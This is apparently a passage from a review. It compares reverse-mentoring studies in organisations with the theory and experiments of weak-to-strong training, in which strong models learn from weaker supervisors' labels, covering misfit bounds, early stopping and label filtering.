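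## Reverse mentoring and leaders who listen: programme reports and field studies

Reverse mentoring, in which juniors teach seniors, is a more direct attempt to make stronger people learn from weaker ones. The seniors are usually better at the job overall and often have some power over the juniors' careers. Raju, Ching and colleagues (2022), in *Does reverse mentoring work in the NHS*, date the practice to 1999, when Jack Welch, then head of General Electric, had 500 managers learn about the internet from younger employees.

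Many later programmes are instead about what it is like to work for the organisation as a junior or as a member of an ethnic minority. Raza and Onyesoh were mentors in one such programme at Guy's and St Thomas', part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It ran from June to December 2018 with more than 70 participants, and paired mostly white senior leaders with junior staff from ethnic minorities. Juniors have an advantage on this topic because they are describing their own experience.

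### Setting up a programme

Madhavanprabhakaran and colleagues describe how to run a reverse mentoring programme in nursing. The organisers first find out what the seniors need to learn and what the juniors know, and match them accordingly. Each pair signs an agreement on goals and rules. The senior then practises the new skill for a fixed period while the junior checks progress. Finally, the organisers decide whether to continue, change or drop the programme.

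In the guide *Reverse Mentoring*, Gordon (2025), a consultant who once mentored the head of the airline Virgin Atlantic, advises against letting seniors pick their own mentors, because this can bring in unconscious bias and narrow the range of views. A senior who picks someone similar will probably get a mentor whose errors are highly correlated with their own. In *Forward Mentoring*, Doles, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot at Indiana University School of Medicine that used a questionnaire to match people with similar goals but different life experiences. This resembles the partial overlap that Cohen and Levinthal recommended for colleagues in a firm.

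Organisers also try to protect the junior. NHS Arden & GEM's *How reverse mentoring can help tackle inequality in the workplace* describes a scheme in which the mentors are volunteers and the sessions are confidential and held at least once a month. Halfway through the Indiana pilot, a senior organiser met the seniors and a junior organiser met the juniors, so each group could raise problems without the other present.

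### Whether the junior really knows more

In *Reverse-mentorship of the core concepts in philosophy and mental health*, Jewell, Kamal and colleagues (2021) write that reverse mentoring works when people recognise the junior as an expert in a particular area. In their example, a trainee psychiatrist in west London with a special interest in the philosophy of psychiatry led a monthly journal club for senior clinicians, who read competing arguments about what mental illness is. In a survey, the seniors generally rated the trainee well for enthusiasm, communication and listening. But these ratings of the teaching don't show whether the seniors understood the philosophy any better afterwards.

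Research integrity might also be a suitable topic for reverse mentoring. Pizzolato and Dierickx (2022), in *Reverse mentoring to enhance research integrity climate*, point out that universities train doctoral students in responsible research but rarely train their professors. They also cite evidence that juniors often know more about open science, which includes practices such as registering a study's design in advance. They suggest that juniors give monthly seminars, run workshops for seniors and help to write recommendations on supervision. The paper reports no results for this proposal, which could put juniors in an awkward position because they may have to tell the professor who supervises them that he or she is doing something wrong.

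Most evaluations of reverse mentoring have no comparison group, but *Promoting pre- and in-service teachers’ digital competence by using reverse mentoring* (Bertram, Baier-Mosch and colleagues, 2023) includes two. Student teachers in Germany took five 90-minute online lessons over 20 weeks on how to teach with digital technology. Then 33 of them each joined a serving teacher for a two-day online workshop. On the first day the student explained digital tools to the teacher, and on the second they planned a lesson together.

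In one comparison group, 57 student teachers took the same lessons but then worked with one another. In the other, 24 serving teachers learned about the tools from a lecturer and planned lessons in pairs. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random. At the start and end of each workshop they gave everyone a knowledge test with open questions and asked them to rate their confidence in using digital technology on a six-point scale. These are the average scores of the people who completed both rounds:

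| Group | Knowledge before | Knowledge after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving teachers with a student mentor | 9.96 | 9.04 | 4.21 | 4.78 |
| Serving teachers with a lecturer | 8.91 | 8.00 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Student teachers acting as mentors | 8.12 | 8.86 | 4.38 | 4.77 |
| Student teachers working together | 10.00 | 9.74 | 4.47 | 4.91 |

Confidence rose in every group, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. Knowledge did not change significantly in any group. Measuring only confidence would have made reverse mentoring look successful.

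The student mentors also started with slightly lower knowledge scores than the teachers they were supposed to teach. This difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the students were ahead. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the students could not offer the teachers many new insights. The averages don't quite prove this, because a student with a lower score might still know about tools the teacher had never used. But if the students had passed on much of that knowledge, the teachers' scores should have risen.

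A longer programme might have done better. The workshop lasted two days, took place online because of the pandemic, and ended with a test, so the teachers had no time to try anything in class first. The teachers were volunteers with an average age of 37. Bertram and colleagues think that teachers over 50 might have had more to learn, and suggest that lesson plans might reveal skills that their test missed.

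These results are somewhat encouraging for reverse mentoring, since teachers gained about as much confidence from a student as from a lecturer. But each group had only about 20 teachers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The Indiana pilot raises a different doubt about what the juniors contributed. Its six sessions covered subjects such as bias, empathy, trust and giving feedback, and the organisers wrote guides with definitions, discussion questions and practice scenarios. The juniors had no special expertise in most of these subjects. A senior who became a better listener may have learned this from the guides, or might have gained as much by discussing them with another senior.

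### Making it safe to correct a senior

Telling senior doctors how they come across is riskier than showing them how to use an app. In Raju's study, six junior doctors (the British term for doctors still in postgraduate training) gave this kind of feedback to five consultants, the fully trained specialists who supervised them. The juniors first met as a group to discuss each consultant's clinical practice, approachability, use of time and four other areas. The researchers combined the comments on each consultant into one document, which a single junior then went through with the consultant in private.

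Raju and colleagues think pooling the feedback may have made the juniors feel safer, since the one who delivered a criticism was speaking for the group. Pooling probably also improved the feedback, because one person's grudge counts for less among six opinions. But the six opinions weren't independent, as the juniors formed them in the same conversation.

Four of the six juniors had concerns beforehand, mostly about rank and about who would take part. Afterwards, participants said no relationship had suffered. The juniors' confidence in giving feedback to seniors rose from 23 to 29 out of 35 (p = 0.04). The consultants' awareness of how others saw them also rose, but this rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). All five consultants said the experience would change their practice, but the researchers did not check whether it had.

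The juniors could also say which consultants they were willing to mentor. Three accepted all five, one accepted four, and two accepted only three. Giving juniors this choice is sensible, but a programme may then never reach the consultants whom juniors find hardest to talk to, who may have the most to learn from them.

An NHS trust in Nottinghamshire dropped the roles of mentor and mentee to reduce the effect of rank. Its programme paired 27 senior leaders with 27 colleagues from ethnic minorities as equal partners for a year. In *Turning hierarchy on its head*, Clifford, Clarke and Conchar (2023) report that 23 of the 26 participants who answered a survey said they would recommend the programme. They also interviewed 12 people, most of whom described a trusting relationship in which rank mattered little.

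One senior leader reported learning nothing new, and thought the pairing might have been easier if the partner had been a mentor: "That would have given her the permission that she needed." The partner also preferred traditional mentoring. This is only one pair, but the comment makes sense, because a junior assigned to teach has a reason to correct a senior, while a junior who is just told that the two are equals may not believe it.

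Browne (2021), in *Exploring Reverse Mentoring; “Win-Win” Relationships in The Multi-Generational Workplace*, found similar worries in interviews with six juniors and four seniors at three large companies. Some juniors feared that if they upset the senior, they would lose a rare chance to spend time with someone powerful. Juniors also tended to think they had to supply expert knowledge, while the seniors wanted a sounding board. This left some juniors afraid that the senior would discover they weren't experts. They ended up writing session notes and action plans for the senior, as an assistant would.

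In Browne's account, it was the seniors who had to make the hierarchy matter less, and trust grew when they admitted their own weaknesses. *Self‐Other Stances in Reverse Mentoring for Workplace Inclusion* (2026), an interview study of pairs at a multinational company based in Australia, also lists showing vulnerability as one way pairs made the relationship mutual, along with switching between the roles of learner and expert.

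### Managers who don't ask

The seniors in these programmes had agreed to listen. Most managers can choose whether to ask their staff for ideas, and if they don't ask, they may hear very little. Browne's seniors suspected that middle managers filtered out unwelcome opinions, and said these managers usually stage-managed site visits to make a good impression.

Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014), in *Managing to Stay in the Dark*, tested whether managers avoid suggestions because they doubt their own competence. They surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company. The managers rated their agreement with statements such as "I am confident that I can perform effectively on many different tasks". Those less confident in themselves as managers asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. Fradera (2014), summarising the study for the British Psychological Society,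 remarks that one might have expected the opposite, because a manager who feels unable to cope alone has the most to gain from help.

Fast and colleagues attribute this to defensiveness, since asking for suggestions can feel like admitting that one isn't up to the job. They found support for this explanation in a second study, an experiment. The survey alone could not rule out other explanations, such as managers losing confidence because their staff never offer useful ideas.

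This is compatible with the laboratory finding that people who feel powerful are more confident and take less advice, because the two findings concern different kinds of confidence. The laboratory participants were confident about an estimate, such as the value of the coins in a jar, while Fast's managers lacked confidence in their ability to do their jobs. A manager can be both overconfident about a decision and insecure in the role, and may then be especially hard to correct, although neither set of studies tested this combination.

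Managers may also have more practical reasons for not asking. *Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* stresses how much control managers have and whether they think long term. This fits the theory of free information, in which a message has value only if it could change what the receiver does. A manager with no budget and no authority to change a procedure gains little by asking for ideas to improve it, and will probably disappoint the people who offer them.

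Two hospital studies looked at how leaders can get people to speak up. Amy Edmondson's *Speaking up in the operating room* (2003) followed 16 teams learning a new technique for heart surgery. The surgeon worked through a small incision and could see less than in an ordinary operation, so relied more on what the rest of the team reported. Teams adopted the technique more successfully if members found it easy to speak up. The most effective leaders explained why the change was worth making and played down differences in rank.

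Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns for their 2006 paper *Making It Safe*. People in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up than people in lower-status ones, but the difference was smaller where leaders invited comments and showed that they appreciated them. Both studies are correlational, so leaders may find it easier to be welcoming in teams that already work well.

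An invitation may get the junior to speak, but the senior can still dismiss the objection, as the surgeon did with the trainee's.

### What the seniors did afterwards

To show that seniors learned something, a study has to find out what they did later, when the junior was no longer there. Doles and colleagues came closer to this than most. They used a model by Donald Kirkpatrick that evaluates training at four levels:

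1. Reaction: whether people liked the training and found it relevant.
2. Learning: whether they gained knowledge or skills.
3. Behaviour: whether they act differently at work.
4. Results: whether the organisation benefits.

The pilot had ten participants, who met in pairs for six sessions over four months. Doles and colleagues assessed the first three levels, but not the fourth, using two surveys, two focus groups and a short questionnaire three months after the pilot ended. The responses were very positive, and some concerned behaviour. For instance, one senior reported taking more time to check in with trainees and learn what they needed.

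All of this evidence came from the participants. The final survey asked how effective the sessions had been at, for example, making them more empathetic, rather than measuring their empathy before and after. The three-month questionnaire asked what they were doing differently "as a result of participating in the program", which encourages people to credit the programme. The researchers could have asked the trainees whether the senior checked in more often. The participants had also volunteered, for $100 each, and Doles and colleagues say they recruited people already committed to personal growth.

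A more specific example of changed behaviour comes from *Empowering Educators*, a study in which student teachers mentored the people who train them. One of these teacher educators ran a similar but longer project the following year and added peer learning, in which students teach one another. The educator was confident that the idea came from the mentoring project. This is one person's account, but it describes an action that a researcher could check.

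Raza and Onyesoh mentored their hospital's director of engineering, meeting him six times in six months. Part of their job was to assess how he performed in team meetings. If mentors did this at the start of a programme and independent observers repeated it a year later, organisers would have a record of any change. That would be better evidence than what exists now, which is mostly testimony. Raza and Onyesoh report that ethnic minority members, including women, came to make up 30% of the engineering board, but they also say the director was already working hard to recruit more women, so he might have achieved the same without mentors.

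The Nottinghamshire evaluation has a similar problem. At least five of the junior partners were promoted during the programme, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have been promoted anyway. The promotions also benefited the juniors, and are little evidence of what the seniors learned. Only about half of the participants answered the survey, and Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that those with something positive to say may have been more likely to reply. One of the three evaluators had also taken part in the programme.

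Research on participants' motives could help explain why some seniors learn more than others. *Skill Development in Reverse Mentoring* (Saksida, Mihelič and Kaše, 2018) examines the motivation of both mentors and learners. Browne counts it among several studies that indicate benefits for both sides but show little about how the relationship forms and what hinders it.

Browne found that some pairs stopped meeting once the junior had passed on what they knew, usually because the senior ended the arrangement or stopped making time for it. This may disappoint organisers who hope for lasting relationships, but it could also mean that the senior had learned what the junior had to teach. How long a pair lasted and how much the two enjoyed it don't show whether the senior learned. On the cancer ward where young nurses taught older colleagues to use computerised charts, the hospital could check by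 counting those colleagues' charting errors a few months after the lessons ended.

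## Mathematical theory of training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Tests like this one, given after teaching ends, are rare in studies of people but routine in weak-to-strong training, where the student often outscores its weak supervisor. This is surprising because training rewards the student only for matching the supervisor's labels, and a student that matched every label would repeat every mistake. Something must therefore keep the student from copying all the labels, and it must prevent the copying of wrong labels more than the copying of correct ones.

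### Errors the student cannot copy

Suppose a weak model overestimates the prices of flats on quiet streets by £10,000 and underestimates those on noisy streets by £10,000. It also adds £30,000 to its estimate if the advertisement has a photograph and subtracts £30,000 if it doesn't, although photographs have nothing to do with the true price. Half of the flats are on quiet streets, and half of the advertisements for each kind of street have photographs.

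A stronger model then trains on these estimates. Its features describe the flat and the street well enough to give the true price, but contain nothing about the advertisement. On quiet streets, half of the estimates are 4 too high and half are 2 too low. The model's features don't distinguish the two groups, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is 1 too high.

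| Flat | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, photograph | +4 | +1 |
| Quiet street, no photograph | −2 | +1 |
| Noisy street, photograph | +2 | −1 |
| Noisy street, no photograph | −4 | −1 |
| Mean squared error | 10 | 1 |

Each pattern of errors can be drawn as an arrow whose squared length is its mean squared error. The street and photograph errors are uncorrelated, so their arrows are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the supervisor's mean squared error as 1² + 3² = 10. Training the student to minimise squared error projects the supervisor's predictions perpendicularly onto the set of predictions that the student can make. This removes the photograph error, because it is at right angles to that set, but the student still has all of the street error.

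If the street error is instead 3 and the photograph error is 1, the supervisor's error is still 10, but the student's is 9.

The student benefits here from lacking a feature, because without it the student can represent the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes. If its features included the photographs, it could copy the supervisor exactly, and with enough labels and training its error would be 10.

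### Why disagreement can measure improvement

The student's misfit is its mean squared difference from the weak labels. In the example, the misfit is 9, which equals the gain from 10 to 1. After the swap, both are 1.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the supervisor's predictions and $s$ the student's, and let $\|\cdot\|^2$ be the average squared size of a difference. Then

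$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|g-f\|^2 - \|g-s\|^2$$

The student therefore beats its supervisor by at least its misfit. The two are exactly equal if the student's possible predictions form a flat space, as they do for linear models. The proof needs four assumptions:

- Squared error is the measure, both in training and in testing.
- The student can represent the truth.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds when researchers train only a network's last, linear layer.
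- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels, over all inputs and not just a sample.

Expanding the square gives

$$\|g-f\|^2 = \|g-s\|^2 + \|s-f\|^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average product. If the last term were negative, the student could get closer to the weak labels by moving slightly from $s$ towards $f$. Convexity allows that move, but $s$ is already the best fit, so the term can't be negative. Dropping it gives the inequality.

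Charikar and colleagues also cover finite samples and students that can only approximate the truth, which adds error terms to the bound. In one test on real molecular data, they trained the same student model to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, using labels from eight supervisors of different sizes. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's error correctly identified the best of the eight resulting students. But every student's actual error was higher than this difference, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1, so each student's gain over its supervisor was smaller than the misfit.

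An incompetent student also disagrees with its supervisor, so a large misfit is not good in itself. When Charikar and colleagues had a good model supervise a poor one, the misfit roughly equalled the accuracy lost. The same happened when they gave both models little pretraining data. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, so it was no longer the stronger model.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does not need a convex set or a student that can represent the truth, but its bound has a correction term. With squared error, this term vanishes if the student matches the average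 of all the supervisors that could have trained it. Supervisors trained on different samples make different chance mistakes, so a student close to their average avoids most of these mistakes but keeps any bias that all the supervisors share.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Suppose two supervisors label the flats. Supervisor A has a street error of 1 and a photograph error of 3, as before, for a total squared error of 10. Supervisor B has a street error of 2 and a photograph error of 1, for a total squared error of 5. B's total is half of A's, but the student inherits only the street errors, so its squared error is 4 after training on B's labels and 1 after training on A's.

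*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's value depends on what is left of its errors after they pass through the student's learning rule. This holds for any linear learning rule, meaning one where training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set separately.

This changes how to combine supervisors. If A and B err in the same direction on the same flats, the formula for combining estimates gives A a weight of zero. Ignoring A is therefore right for someone who wants to use the estimates directly, but someone who wants to train the student should ignore B instead, unless negative weights are possible. Li and Cai prove that using the wrong weights can multiply the student's avoidable error by any factor, however large.

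In Li and Cai's simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. All of their experiments use synthetic data, and no one knows how often accuracy is a misleading guide to a supervisor's value in practice.

### What clean labels can settle

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to work out a supervisor's value. In the flats example, we can see without knowing the true prices that supervisor A and its student differ by 3 on every flat. If photographs have nothing to do with price, that difference is the supervisor's error, and the student has improved from 10 to 1. If instead flats with photographs are worth 3 more than the student's features suggest, and flats without them 3 less, the supervisor's error is only 1 and the student's is 10, even though the flats, the supervisor's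 labels and the student are the same in both cases.

Li and Cai construct a similar pair of cases and prove that, for any method without clean labels, the chance of misjudging whether training helps is 50% or higher in at least one of them.

Clean labels resolve this, and a small number may be enough, because they are needed only to estimate a few averages, such as how closely true prices follow the photographs, and not to teach the student the whole task. To weight $m$ supervisors, researchers need to estimate at most $m-1$ numbers, however many features the student has. With $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, so doubling the number of labels halves this bound.

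Li and Cai also simulated the simpler decision of whether to train on each supervisor's labels or use them directly. If what the student failed to absorb was the same for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough to make all the decisions correctly 90% of the time, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. If what it failed to absorb was unrelated from one supervisor to the next, the number of labels needed rose from 175 with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

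Researchers with enough clean labels can train the student on those alone. Weak supervisors are worth using if clean labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and some combination of the supervisors captures most of what the student has to learn.

### When the student could copy the errors

The student that prices flats cannot represent the photograph error, but a large language model can probably represent most of a small model's mistakes. Something else must therefore keep it from copying them.

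A student can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes if the supervisor labels similar examples correctly. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a very crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label if the counts are equal. It would get "an incredible waste of two hours" wrong but "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake on the first review without contradicting the correct label on the second.

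The theory requires that wrongly labelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours, which Lang and colleagues call expansion. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate within a class and $c$ the strength of the expansion. If the student always treats neighbours alike, and $c$ and its fit to the weak labels meet certain conditions, then

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with weak labels} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

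Without expansion, the bound is the sum of the two error rates, but strong expansion makes the last term negative, and the bound can fall below $\alpha$.

On negative reviews, where the estimated expansion was 0.85, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. On positive reviews, where it was 0.50, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. A tighter version of the bound gave limits of 5% and 37% on the student's error, so it correctly indicated which class would improve. The student also learned to judge reviews that the supervisor had left unlabelled, with errors of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. These are the worst results from five training runs on a single task.

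The student's features also matter. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could match the supervisor's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) traces the effect to examples that contain both an easy clue and a hard one. For example, a supervisor that recognises dogs only by their faces correctly labels pictures that show both a face and a tail, and the student can learn about tails from these pictures. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, where the supervisor would be guessing.

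### Stopping early and limiting the labels

A student that could eventually copy all of its supervisor's labels, including the errors, may still be more accurate than the supervisor partway through training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in small steps, and the model learns some patterns faster than others. In a linear model, the share of a pattern learned by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the pattern's learning speed. If the truth has a speed of 1 and the supervisor's error has a speed of 0.1, then by time 3 the student has learned 95% of the truth and 26% of the error. By time 50 it has learned more than 99% of both.

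According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that early stopping produces a gain in random-feature networks, where only the last layer learns. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found something similar in a small network that learns its own features. With plenty of data, the student reached almost zero error while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. When they trained it further, until it matched all the weak labels, its error rose to nearly the supervisor's.

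Early stopping works only if the supervisor's errors are harder to learn than the truth. If a supervisor prefers longer answers, for example, a student could learn that preference very early.

Limiting the number of weak labels can have a similar effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi study a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, trained the same way without early stopping. If the model has 1,000 coefficients, 1,000 of the supervisor's labels are generally enough to determine them all, and the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, many sets of coefficients fit, and the training rule picks the set whose coefficients are smallest overall. The student therefore loses some of what the supervisor got right, along with some of its errors.

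The student therefore outperforms the supervisor only with certain numbers of labels. It learns too little of the truth if it has too few, and also copies the supervisor's noise if it has too many. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, these numbers may form one range, form two separate ranges, or include every number too small for the student to copy the supervisor exactly. When the student has more features than the supervisor, either the number of labels or the number of features can filter out the noise, whichever is scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated the gain.

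Charikar's bound improves with more weak labels, which seems to support the opposite advice, but the effect of extra labels depends on whether the student can represent the supervisor's errors. If it can't, extra labels only reduce sampling noise. If it can, they help it copy those errors. A misfit that keeps falling towards zero as researchers add labels is therefore a warning sign, because a student with no misfit is the same as its supervisor.

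### What pretraining contributes

Much of a language model's advantage over its supervisor comes from pretraining, when it learns from a large body of text before being trained for a particular task. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a hard task as finding one correct direction among very many. A student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress, even with correct labels. If pretraining has brought the student close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels brings it closer, until the supervisor's bias prevents further progress.

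The proof covers only starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the network, but in simulations the method worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

Yao and colleagues then tested saved copies of two language models from throughout their pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on labels from a model of about a billion parameters to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest copies, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later copies did, until the improvement levelled off. The early failures are unsurprising, since a large model at the start of pretraining is not really stronger than its supervisor yet. The more informative result is that performance closely followed how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal features.

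Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study how weak labels can help a student learn a feature that pretraining has only roughly located. Their student is a two-layer network. Pretraining has identified the small region of its inputs that matters for each task, but not the exact direction within that region. The student generates examples from the region, and a weak supervisor that specialises in the task scores them. The number of examples the student needs depends on the size of the region rather than the much larger number of input dimensions.

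In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a region of 128, the student's neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, where 1 is perfect. Its neurons for another task stayed aligned with their own direction at nearly 1.0. Ordinary training on correct labels pulled those other neurons towards the target task, but it also used examples from outside the region, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. The student's proven advantage over its supervisor is that it keeps abilities the supervisor never had. The theorem doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor at the target task, because the supervisor's error limits how precisely the student can find the right direction.

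### What linear models leave out

In the linear theories, training changes only how much weight the student gives to fixed features. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend this simplification in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is approximately linear too. But Burns and colleagues got better results from training the whole student than from training only a final layer, so changes in the features seem to account for part of the gain.

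If features can change, the student may become able to represent a mistake during training, so which errors it inherits and which it filters out are no longer fixed. Li and Cai's method also relies on linearity, because mixing labels in a linear model is equivalent to mixing the students trained on each supervisor's labels. In a nonlinear network, two supervisors' labels can interact, so testing each supervisor separately may not reveal the best mixture. The theories that allow features to change, such as those of Oh and colleagues and Awano and Suzuki, cover two-layer networks on artificial data.

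### Supervisors and partner firms

How much a student gains from a weak supervisor depends on both of them, just as Lane and Lubatkin argued that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on which firm it is learning from. Supervisor A is better for a student that can't represent photographs. Supervisor B is better for a student that can, because that student copies all of its supervisor's mistakes and ends up with an error of 5 from B instead of 10 from A.

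A theorem shows that fit matters for linear students, but the evidence that it matters between firms is mixed. Lane and Lubatkin expected similarity between firms to help, whereas in the theory similarity between student and supervisor can do harm. The student needs features that suit the task, but any feature that lets it represent the supervisor's mistakes also lets it learn them.

The comparison between human organizations and model training fails most clearly on motive. A manager may reject a good idea because it came from a rival or a junior, but a student model has no motive to reject a label. It avoids learning an error only when its features, the number of labels or the length of training prevent it from fitting that error, and the same limits can prevent it from learning something true. With enough capacity, labels and training, it will fit every label, including the wrong ones.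 A firm that ignores good ideas can start rewarding managers who use them, but developers whose student copies bad labels have to change the features, the labels or the training, and they need some clean labels to check whether the change helped.

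## Experiments in training strong models on weak models' labels

Researchers who run weak-to-strong experiments usually have clean labels, which they hide from the student and later use to score it. This lets them measure how much the student gained, but finding out where the gain came from has been harder.

### Results by task

In their original experiments, Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task. The first was 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, which they turned into two-way choices. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best first move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. The student nearly always outperformed its supervisor,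 but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Higher PGR | Rewarding the student's confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the models were close in size | Lower PGR | Intermediate models |
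| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little benefit | Extra training on the text of the replies |

The poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying of the three, because that task is the closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues could not explain why results were so much worse there than on the language benchmarks.

To discourage the student from copying the weak labels, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if the weak label contradicts it. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term made results slightly worse for smaller students, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

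In chess, results improved when the smallest model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next. The same chain did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. The researchers got an extra 0.1 to 0.2 in reward modelling by first training the student to predict the text of the replies, without indicating which ones people preferred.

Students copied some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every weak label once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks, but finding that peak requires clean labels.

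Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. This may not hold when people are the supervisors, because a model trained on human writing, such as GPT-4, has had much more training in predicting people's mistakes than in predicting those of a small language model.

### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Some of the variation between tasks depends on how alike the two models' mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91% instead, the score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues' version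 also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Researchers paired four supervisor models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three student models of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The more alike a supervisor and student were before this training, the less the student improved (correlation −0.85). Much of that relationship came from differences in the accuracy gap between the two models. After controlling for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

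Supervisors with different weaknesses may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

### Filtering the weak labels

Another way to get more out of a supervisor is to throw away its wrong labels. What a model reports about its own confidence is often unreliable, but its internal state may contain a better signal. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a filter on this idea:

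1. The weak model answers questions from a benchmark with known answers.
2. For each answer, the researchers record the numbers in the model's last layer as it produces the final word or symbol.
3. They train a small network to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
4. The weak model answers new questions, and the small network scores each answer.
5. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

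For questions about world knowledge, they trained the filter on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to five other benchmarks, mostly about science. One supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, was right on only 52.6% of the test questions, but 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. The other, OLMo2-1B, was right on 43.1%. The table shows results for the largest student of each family, with the same number of labels in every kind of training. The recovery column gives the paper's own measure of success.

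| Student's training | Qwen3-14B accuracy | PGR | Recovery | OLMo2-13B accuracy | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.78 | 0 | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0 |
| Random weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 74.7% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Filtered weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 80.9% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Correct labels | 87.0% | 1 | 1 | 81.2% | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen student did nearly as well with random weak labels as with filtered ones, but filtering accounted for almost all of the OLMo student's gain.

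In chess, students trained on filtered weak labels sometimes outscored those trained on correct ones. The Qwen supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of puzzles, but the largest student scored 44.1% after training on its filtered labels and 39.9% after training on official solutions to randomly chosen puzzles. Most of this gap comes from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official ones, the student scored 43.6%. The filter selects easier puzzles more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because training on random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. The "ceiling" in the PGR formula therefore depends on which training examples are used to measure it.

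Repeating the process from one model size to the next raised the largest student's score to 48.2%, so chains of supervisors worked in chess here too. But filtered labels did not always work as well as correct ones. In chess, the largest OLMo student scored 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

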